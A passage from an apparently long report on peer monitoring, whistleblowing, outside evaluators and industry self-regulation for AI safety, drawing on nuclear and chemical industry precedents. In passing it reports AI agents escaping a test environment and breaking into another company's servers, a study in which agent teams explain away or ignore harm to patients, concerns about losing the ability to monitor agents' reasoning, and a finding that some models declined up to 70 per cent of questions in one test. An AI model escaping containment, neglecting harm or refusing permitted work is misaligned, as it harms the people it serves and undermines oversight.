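| Code review | Each change to the code, line by line | Withhold approval until the author fixes it | Reading time and some friction |
| Two-person approval | A request to do something sensitive, such as copying model weights | Refuse it | A minute, and the annoyance of whoever is waiting |
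| Launch review | Test results and plans for a new product | Object, and sometimes delay the launch | Hours of reading, and opposing many people at once |
| Blameless incident write-up | What went wrong and the steps that led to it | Propose fixes and chase them up | Time, and admitting their own mistakes |
| Anonymous report | Any breach of company policy they know about | Alert an executive or the board | The risk that someone guesses who wrote it |

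Anthropic listed two-person approval for access to model weights among the ASL-3 security measures it announced in May 2025. The rule can stop a lone thief if the second person reads the request. Someone who approves 40 requests a day and has never seen a bad one will probably approve the next without reading it.

A launch review involves more people and more money, and a determined team can bypass it. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from a safety board the two companies shared. Microsoft first denied using OpenAI's new model in the tests, but later admitted that some had included an early version of GPT-4 that the board had not reviewed.

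An incident write-up is *blameless* if it assumes that everyone acted sensibly on what they knew at the time, so that nobody has a reason to hide a mistake. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson found evidence for this approach in hospitals, where nursing units with better leaders recorded more drug errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. A company that punishes the teams with the most incidents will therefore tend to get fewer reports.

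Anonymous reporting is useful when an employee is afraid to raise a breach openly. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic promised a route to the board for reports about that officer. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, Anthropic said it expected to publish more about its whistleblowing arrangements soon.

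Most of these routines miss skipped access reviews, because they involve a colleague only when something happens. Code review starts when an engineer submits a change, and a write-up starts after an incident. An engineer who skips an access review submits nothing and causes no visible incident, so no colleague is asked to look. A company can fix this by making accounts expire, as in the earlier example, so that an engineer who wants to keep one open has to ask a second engineer to approve each renewal.

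### What reviewers catch and miss

Code reviewers spend much of their effort on things other than finding bugs. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied code review at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013). Developers most often gave finding defects as their reason for doing reviews, but only 14 per cent of the 570 review comments that Bacchelli and Bird sorted were about defects, mostly small errors of logic. Twice as many suggested ways to make the code tidier or easier to read. To find a deeper fault, a reviewer has to understand how the change affects the rest of the program, and many didn't have the time or background to do this.

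Reviewers do worse at finding security flaws. Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known flaws, for *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013). None found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't reliably better. Adding reviewers helps only gradually. If each one independently spots a third of the flaws, two will find 56 per cent and three 70 per cent. Real reviewers will do worse if they miss the same flaws, or if each assumes that another is reading carefully. Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues found in 2018 that more than three quarters of changes at Google had only one reviewer.

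In *Less is More* (2022), Larissa Braz and colleagues asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review a code change online. Telling reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Also giving them a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers had tailored it to the flaws in the code.

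Much of the problem was therefore inattention, since reviewers could find these flaws when they looked for them. The eightfold gain probably wouldn't last in daily work, where nearly every change is harmless and the same reminder appears each morning. A company could show the reminder only for changes that affect who can access the model weights.

### Why colleagues keep quiet

Finding a problem is no use if everyone leaves reporting it to someone else. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. One of the voices they heard was a recording of someone who seemed to have a seizure. Among students who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent reported the seizure before it ended, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought one other person could hear and 31 per cent of those who thought four others could. Darley and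 Latané called this *diffusion of responsibility*.

These figures imply that extra witnesses barely changed the chance that anyone would report. If two real listeners each had a 62 per cent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one would report is 1 − 0.38² = 86 per cent. With five listeners at 31 per cent each, it is 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84 per cent. Later research found that the effect is weaker in obviously dangerous emergencies, but an out-of-date access list does not look like one.

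People also keep quiet to protect themselves. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in various industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85 per cent recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. They most often feared being seen as a complainer or troublemaker. Many also thought that speaking up would make no difference, and a promise of protection does not address that reason.

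Two interview studies from 2023, before the recent growth of AI safety teams, describe the same pressures among technology workers. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Sanna Ali and colleagues studied staff whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches and measurable targets, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on to persuade people. Because the companies had no settled way of handling ethical problems, anyone who raised one took a considerable personal risk, which Ali and colleagues found was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds.

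In *It's about power*, David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people and conducted 21 interviews, and found that engineers could usually identify what worried them but often couldn't do anything about it, in some cases because they needed the job too much to risk it. Caitlin Lancaster and colleagues (2024) titled a later study of AI professionals after a participant's remark: *It's Everybody's Role to Speak Up... But Not Everyone Will*.

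People with strong concerns may be more likely to volunteer for such studies, and many of the concerns were far more contentious than an old account. An engineer who questions a military contract is challenging the company's strategy. Asking a teammate to finish an access review should be much safer, because the company already says it wants that done. It becomes risky when the review is holding up a launch or when the engineer has to go over a manager's head.

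### The dismissals at OpenAI

The three best-known recent cases happened on the same day, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation.

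In September an article described a design that makes the reasoning of OpenAI's new model Astra less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Its security team asked Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with an outside safety researcher. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

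Korbak said a manager had told him, only orally and without details, that he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denied. The three told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled, in an article carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

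OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces the full statement, which also promised to go ahead with outside assessors. OpenAI has not published the evidence, possibly for good legal reasons, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

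The effect on other staff depends less on which account is true than on whether they know what the three did wrong. Engineers who know what is forbidden can still do everything that is allowed, while those who don't will avoid much of it and may avoid outside safety groups altogether. In the earlier example of a team of ten, a colleague who complained about a skipped review lost 2 units through awkwardness and gained 1. If that colleague also believes there is a 1 per cent chance of losing a job worth 500 units, the expected loss from complaining rises from 2 units to 7, whether or not the belief is correct.

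The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the researchers told OpenAI's safety committee in a letter that the abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture" of the company. Nobody has measured this effect, and the people claiming it are in a dispute with the company. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's current staff had said nothing in public, which could reflect fear or ordinary discretion about a personnel matter. The researchers also asked OpenAI to clearly state how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and Mowshowitz wrote that whether those rules were clear and good would be a key early test. Written rules would help even if the dismissals were fully justified.

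### What the law protects

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for stronger protection for whistleblowers in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. OpenAI had recently dropped exit agreements under which departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

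They asked companies to make four promises: to make no agreements that forbid criticism over risks; to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation; to support a culture of open criticism; and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed. These commitments would be voluntary, with the weaknesses of any promise that a company polices itself.

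California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks, also bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

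The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who notices a neglected access list may not qualify. It also applies only to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's own superiors, or colleagues with the power to investigate. The provision would not by itself protect someone who took a concern to METR, a journalist, or an independent researcher.

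A neglected access list probably isn't a catastrophic danger on its own. But if the company's published framework promises access reviews, neglecting them may violate the law, and a covered employee can safely report that. Writing a dull practice into the framework can therefore protect the colleague who complains when it lapses. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, goes further by explicitly covering security lapses that could let a foreign entity steal AI technology.

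### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders have less to fear from the company than its employees do. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access" too. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that these evaluators could speak directly to employees and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. The two companies have since set very different terms for their evaluators.

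| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic tells staff to share information, with some exceptions | Staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance; for others, Apollo must involve OpenAI first |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Internal Slack messages, among other things |
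| Publishing | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and a Reuters report published by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, describe METR's terms. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

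OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, each for a limited task. Apollo, for instance, is assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

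In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the four organisations had access to OpenAI's Slack and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations, and that assessors can ask to talk to staff who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised, although the company wasn't forced to admit any assessors.

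Outsiders with good access can find things that a company's own reports leave out. METR began studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving before the arrangement for embedded evaluators. The study also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

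Evaluators are much less able to replace colleagues in everyday matters. Anthropic had about 3,000 employees in late 2025, so even then six evaluators would have been one for every 500. The evaluators study the risks of models, and none of their announced tasks includes checking whether each team has done its access reviews. An evaluator also wouldn't know that an account's owner had moved to another team in March, while an engineer who sat nearby would know but might be afraid to mention it. After the dismissals, Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

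Evaluators can help an employee who fears retaliation only if the two can talk in private. METR proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews. At OpenAI, Apollo must tell the company before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list, so the arrangement doesn't protect anyone worried about retaliation. Even if a conversation is private, the company may be able to identify the source if only three people knew about the problem. An evaluator could reduce this risk by interviewing everyone on a team and asking each person the same questions, so that no one has to come forward.

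### Who is the peer when AI writes the code?

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and other AI systems may review it. Employees at Anthropic who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and productivity isn't the same as volume of code. But suppose an engineer used to submit five changes a week, and a colleague spent half an hour reviewing each. Twelve times as many changes would take 30 hours a week to review, so the colleague would have to skim them or pass them to an AI.

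Engineers may also know less about each other's work. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study of its own engineers, many took questions to Claude that they would once have asked a colleague. Those questions had shown colleagues what others were working on. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, asked in 2025 who is responsible if an agent runs for weeks and then hacks the company's own systems. In the past that would have been "a punishable offense", he said in Fox Business' *Anthropic anticipates AI virtual employees coming in next year, security leader says*. Peer pressure works because people care what their colleagues think of them, and an agent has no job or reputation to lose.

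In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents take less responsibility for safety in a team than alone. In their standard team, a manager agent split a programming job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coder agents. All nine ran on the same Claude model. For comparison, a single agent did the whole job. The researchers repeated this with five models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

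One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested each program on the records of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Every agent knew that the program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of the cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so a program within budget could treat at most 14 people and had to miss at least half of the sepsis cases. Each agent therefore had to decide which goal to give up.

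Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 with the two less capable models. On another job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. No one could have predicted a team's behavior by testing a single agent.

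Srinivasan and colleagues found that no form of review they tested reliably closed the gap. They tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having coders review one another, having the manager review everything, and telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap either, nor did requiring coders to take concerns to the manager.

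The reliable remedy was for the manager to name one coder as *safety lead* and write a document setting out what safety required. The lead was responsible for making the finished system safe and could change any file, whoever had written it. Appointing a lead without the document worked in most cases, though unevenly.

To find out why, the researchers had another AI model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Team agents did all three less often. They were also more likely to explain the harm away, ignore it or treat it as another agent's problem. The researchers then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the standard team remained after accounting for those three behaviours.

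| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the standard team | Advantage left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 points | 4 points |
| Group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points | 12 points |

Naming a lead helped mostly because someone then ran the whole program and fixed what was wrong. The document barely changed those behaviours, and seems to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the program. This analysis can't prove the cause, since runs that were more careful for some other reason would also have included more testing. The explanation was also weaker for the news recommender, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. The evidence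 that naming a lead helps is stronger, because the researchers made that change themselves. All five models were Anthropic's, and other companies' agents may behave differently.

Safety-minded review failed here, although Braz's human reviewers did much better when told to think about security. Apart from the difference between people and agents, the most likely reason is that Braz put the flaw in the code people were reading, whereas in the sepsis job every part could look correct while the assembled program sent sick patients home. Only an agent that ran the whole program would find out. Reviews of access to model weights can fail in the same way. Each team's access list may look reasonable to that team's reviewer, while someone who has moved between three teams has collected permissions that nobody would have granted together.

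A company could therefore make one engineer responsible for the combined list and let them close any account without asking its owner's manager. AI agents could do the tedious work of finding accounts that nobody has used for ninety days. A named person should still be responsible, because a person can be praised for the work and can lose a deposit over it. If a manager tells them to stop, they also have a legal right to report it, provided that the company has made managing this risk part of their job and put access reviews in its framework.

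## Can competing companies hold one another to safety practices?

An AI company that puts one engineer in charge of every access list pays for that engineer's time, while a rival can spend the same hours on its product. The leaders of both companies might want careful security across the industry and still cut back on security at their own company. Competitors have sometimes overcome this problem by inspecting and ranking one another, most successfully in American nuclear power. Chemical companies also promised to improve safety, but they didn't let anyone check whether they had, and they achieved much less.

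### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to work safely. Their profits depend on both choices:

| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A is safe | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A is unsafe | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If B is safe, A gets 4 by being unsafe and only 3 by being safe. If B is unsafe, A gets 1 by being unsafe and 0 by being safe. Being unsafe *dominates*, meaning that it gives A more whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3 by being safe. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

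Now suppose both companies sign a contract that fines either one 2 for working unsafely. A company that cheats alone then gets 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by working safely. If both cheat, each gets −1, so even a company that expects its rival to cheat does better to work safely and get 0.

The fine works only if someone is likely to notice the cheating. If inspectors catch 40 per cent of cheats, the expected fine is 0.8, and a company that cheats alone can expect a payoff of 3.2. To deter it, inspectors would have to catch more than half of cheats, or the fine would have to exceed 2.5 at the 40 per cent rate. Inspection is the difficult part when the work is as hard to see as an access review.

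The companies can also sustain safety without a fine if neglect is less profitable to begin with. Suppose customers avoid careless companies, so that the 4 in the table falls to 2. A company that expects its rival to be safe now prefers safety, by 3 to 2, while one that expects its rival to be unsafe still prefers neglect, by 1 to 0. This is an *assurance game*. If A thinks B will be safe with probability p, safety brings A 3p and neglect brings 2p + (1 − p), so A does better with safety when p is above one half. A trustworthy report that B is doing its access reviews would then be enough to make A prefer safety.

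### Do the companies want the same thing?

Karnofsky, who led the writing of Anthropic's current safety policy, doubts that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that some developers don't want to slow down and either don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He said these developers would welcome a pause by Anthropic because it would improve their chances of winning and make it easier for them to hire.

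Players in a prisoner's dilemma welcome a rival's restraint too, but a company has a reason to sign an agreement only if it prefers restraint on both sides to an all-out race. Both companies in the table do, because restraint gives them 3 each and a race gives them 1 each. A company that thinks the dangers are imaginary and expects to win the race might value it at 3.5. That company would turn down any reciprocal deal, and only a government could make it take part.

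Others think the dilemma is real. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a 2019 paper in which Amanda Askell and colleagues described the race to cut safety as a dilemma of this kind. Some later events support this view. When Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

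A company gives up nothing by making an endorsement, so an endorsement is weak evidence of what it would do. The two views may also be true of different companies. In that case, the willing companies can still make a deal among themselves, but it will last only if the others are too far behind to take advantage of it.

### A model of voluntary commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) extended the game to a race with many rounds. In each round, a developer can work safely, which costs money and moves it forward one step, or unsafely, which costs nothing and moves it forward s steps (s > 1). The winner takes a large prize, and developers who finish together share it. An unsafe winner suffers a disaster with probability p and loses everything it has gained.

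Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones but lose their winnings with probability p. When the prize is large, the pair therefore does better by being safe if s(1 − p) is below 1, which means p is above 1 − 1/s. But developers in the model copy whichever strategy earns more for the individual, so safety spreads without help only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. When p is between the two thresholds, developers are unsafe even though they would all gain if everyone were safe.

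Han and colleagues then let developers promise to be safe before the race begins. The promise takes effect only if both make it, and only someone who has made it can be punished. The punishment slows the cheat down. If the other developer imposes it, that developer loses some speed too. An institution outside the race can impose it without that loss. With punishment by peers, developers choose among five strategies:

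| Strategy | Signs the agreement? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing signatory | Yes | Safe if the other signs, otherwise unsafe; punishes cheats |
| Lenient signatory | Yes | The same, but leaves punishment to others |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe |
| Safe outsider | No | Safe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Unsafe |

Open risk-takers took over when the risk of disaster was low, and punishing signatories took over when it was moderate. When the risk was high, safe outsiders took over, because nobody needed an agreement to be careful. Punishing signatories never punish open risk-takers, who have promised nothing. They succeed because they don't work safely when facing an open risk-taker, who therefore gains no advantage over them. When two punishing signatories meet, both work safely and earn more.

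When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survived. Having an institution punish cheats instead produced similar results overall and avoided the second-order free-rider problem, since no signatory had to give up speed to punish another.

Han and colleagues also tested a version without promises, in which all unsafe work could be punished. When punishment was effective and did little harm to the punisher, it suppressed risk-taking even when the risk was low, which they call over-regulation. That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that causes it. With s at 1.5, unsafe work is therefore the best outcome for everyone even when the chance of disaster is 30 per cent. If a disaster also harmed the public, safe work would be worthwhile at a much lower risk, and letting open risk-takers opt out would be far less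 attractive.

The model also assumes that developers can see whether a rival has kept its promise and can slow it down if it hasn't, but an AI company can't easily do either. Developers in the model learn by copying one another over many races, whereas the real industry has a handful of leading companies that may race only once. The model's most useful result is that signatories who punish succeed because their promise binds only if the other side also makes it, so a careful company isn't held to a promise its rival hasn't made.

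### Nuclear power plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every American utility with a nuclear plant faced the public alarm that followed, however good its own record. By December the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which it still funds. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, utilities supported INPO because they recognised that each one's actions affected all the others. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is named for this predicament and describes the surprising success of the self-regulation that resulted.

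INPO sends teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, to inspect each site and grade it from 1 (best) to 4. Outsiders don't see the reports. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session each year where INPO shows chief executives a ranking of the best to worst performers. Grades also affect what a plant pays for insurance, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

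These arrangements reward maintenance that customers and journalists will not hear about. A plant manager who pays for it can expect a better grade, and the chief executive can expect the respect of the few people who run similar plants. Confidentiality probably makes staff more willing to show inspectors their problems. In slides for CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, INPO's former head James Ellis listed confidentiality as a source of accountability, along with grades, industry pressure and insurance rates.

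Peer pressure took time to work. According to the CSIS slides, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority. Peer pressure also needed government help. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

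The blogger Devanney gives most of the credit to insurance. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners share the cost of a serious accident at any one plant, and Devanney argues that insuring a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible. Insurance surely strengthens INPO today. But in 1979 the law limited each reactor's contribution to $5 million per accident, so the owners probably founded INPO more out of fear that the government would close plants or stop licensing them.

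The country has had no comparable nuclear accident since. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to this, because every utility with a plant joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison, and the government tightened its own rules at the same time. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, its co-chairman said the body would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported.

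Membership may also be getting harder to maintain. Camacho reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear startups are balking at joining INPO. A newcomer has less to lose from an accident elsewhere than a utility with ten reactors does, and inspections burden a small company more.

### Chemical companies

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the American chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accident prevention and dealing with neighbours. Members had to promise to follow the codes. But for more than a decade they reported on their own progress, and the association had no regular outside inspections and didn't expel members for falling behind.

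Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Members improved no faster than non-members, and more slowly on some measures. King and Lenox concluded that without explicit sanctions, companies could benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others.

Companies choose whether to join, so members and non-members may differ in other ways. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covered 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

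The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that Responsible Care cut the accident rate at members' plants by more than two thirds between 1988 and 2005. Both estimates depend on statistical assumptions about why companies joined, and an effect this large calls for some caution.

If both are right, the difference probably comes from who bears the harm. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, so a manager who learns how to prevent one has good reason to do it. There is less reason to prevent emissions, which drift over other people. The theft of an AI model falls somewhere between, since it harms both the owner and the public.

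In the 2000s the association began requiring outside auditors to certify members' management systems. The few studies covering the years since don't clearly show that certification reduced pollution or accidents. The auditors check that a company has procedures and follows them, which is easier for the company than lowering its emissions.

### Which conditions do AI companies share?

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals before certification | AI companies |
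|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | INPO, with staff from other plants | Nobody from outside, as a rule | Evaluators chosen by each company |
| What a laggard loses | Standing among chief executives, and money on insurance | Very little | Very little, unless the failure becomes public |
| Regulator in the background | One that can close a plant | Several that limit emissions | No dedicated federal regulator |
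| Competition among members | Weak | Strong | Very strong |
| Effect of one member's accident on the rest | Severe | Some loss of public trust | Some, but rivals may also gain customers |

AI companies share only some of the consequences of one another's incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed cases in which models reached systems outside their test environments, and in September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and others. One company's incident can therefore bring scrutiny to its rivals. But a customer who loses faith in one AI company can switch to another the same day. In 1979, most electricity customers had only one supplier, so a utility lost nothing by helping another run its plant well.

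The government can also act against AI companies, though not in a way that supports peer monitoring. It has used export controls to keep Anthropic's most capable models off the market, a precedent that worries the libertarian Cato Institute. This power frightens companies, but it rewards careful upkeep of safety practices only if officials use it against companies that do badly in inspections. Nuclear companies took critical letters from INPO, their industry's self-monitoring body, seriously because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was watching the same plants for the same faults.

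### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can try to protect itself by making its promise conditional, as the punishing signatories do in Han's model. Anthropic did this in version 3.0 of its policy. According to *Time*, it promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders thought that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

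A promise to match rivals can raise standards if each company has to keep up with the best of the others, but not if all of them are equally careless, because each already matches the rest. The escape clauses in Anthropic's old policy and OpenAI's safety framework could instead lower standards, because one careless competitor could release everyone else from their commitments. A company also has to know what its rivals are doing to match them. In late 2024, most companies that had pledged to secure their model weights disclosed almost nothing about how they did it.

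OpenAI's charter contains an older and more dramatic conditional promise. OpenAI will stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building *artificial general intelligence*, which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The charter says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. As Felstead points out, the charter doesn't define which projects would qualify or how close they must be. Rivals therefore can't rely on the promise, and OpenAI could always say that the conditions hadn't been met.

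### Testing each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried a form of peer monitoring. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than its own to go along with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

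A rival makes a good inspector in some respects, because it has the expertise and a strong reason to look hard for faults. It also has a reason to exaggerate them, although others can check its findings if it publishes its methods. But the companies were testing models that customers could already use, so the tests could have revealed a danger only after release. Felstead hopes for closer collaboration that would include monitoring earlier in development.

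Such tests also don't check whether a company keeps up its security. Anthropic's researchers could ask GPT-4o thousands of questions without finding out who had access to its weights. To learn that, they would have needed to see OpenAI's access lists and talk to its staff, as INPO's teams do at a nuclear plant.

### Calls for an industry body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded safety body. By September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for several weeks and were working on an industry standards body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Sam Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that the companies would have to create the body without waiting for the government to lead.

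INPO's history suggests that a safety body can be useful even when the industry funds it. Such a body faces a harder test when it criticises a company that pays for it. INPO's members backed it after the early challenges because they feared a government shutdown more than they disliked the criticism. An AI body would face the same challenge with less backing, and it would depend on its largest members more than they depended on it.

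On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes a July statement, apparently this letter, about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories were describing a prisoner's dilemma that their own companies face. Their letter shows that many of the people doing the work would prefer restraint by all companies, though employees don't decide whether their company signs an agreement.

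### The White House accord

The broadest agreement so far came on 29 September 2026, when the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence.) The text is only 308 words long. In it, each company promises four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes in full:

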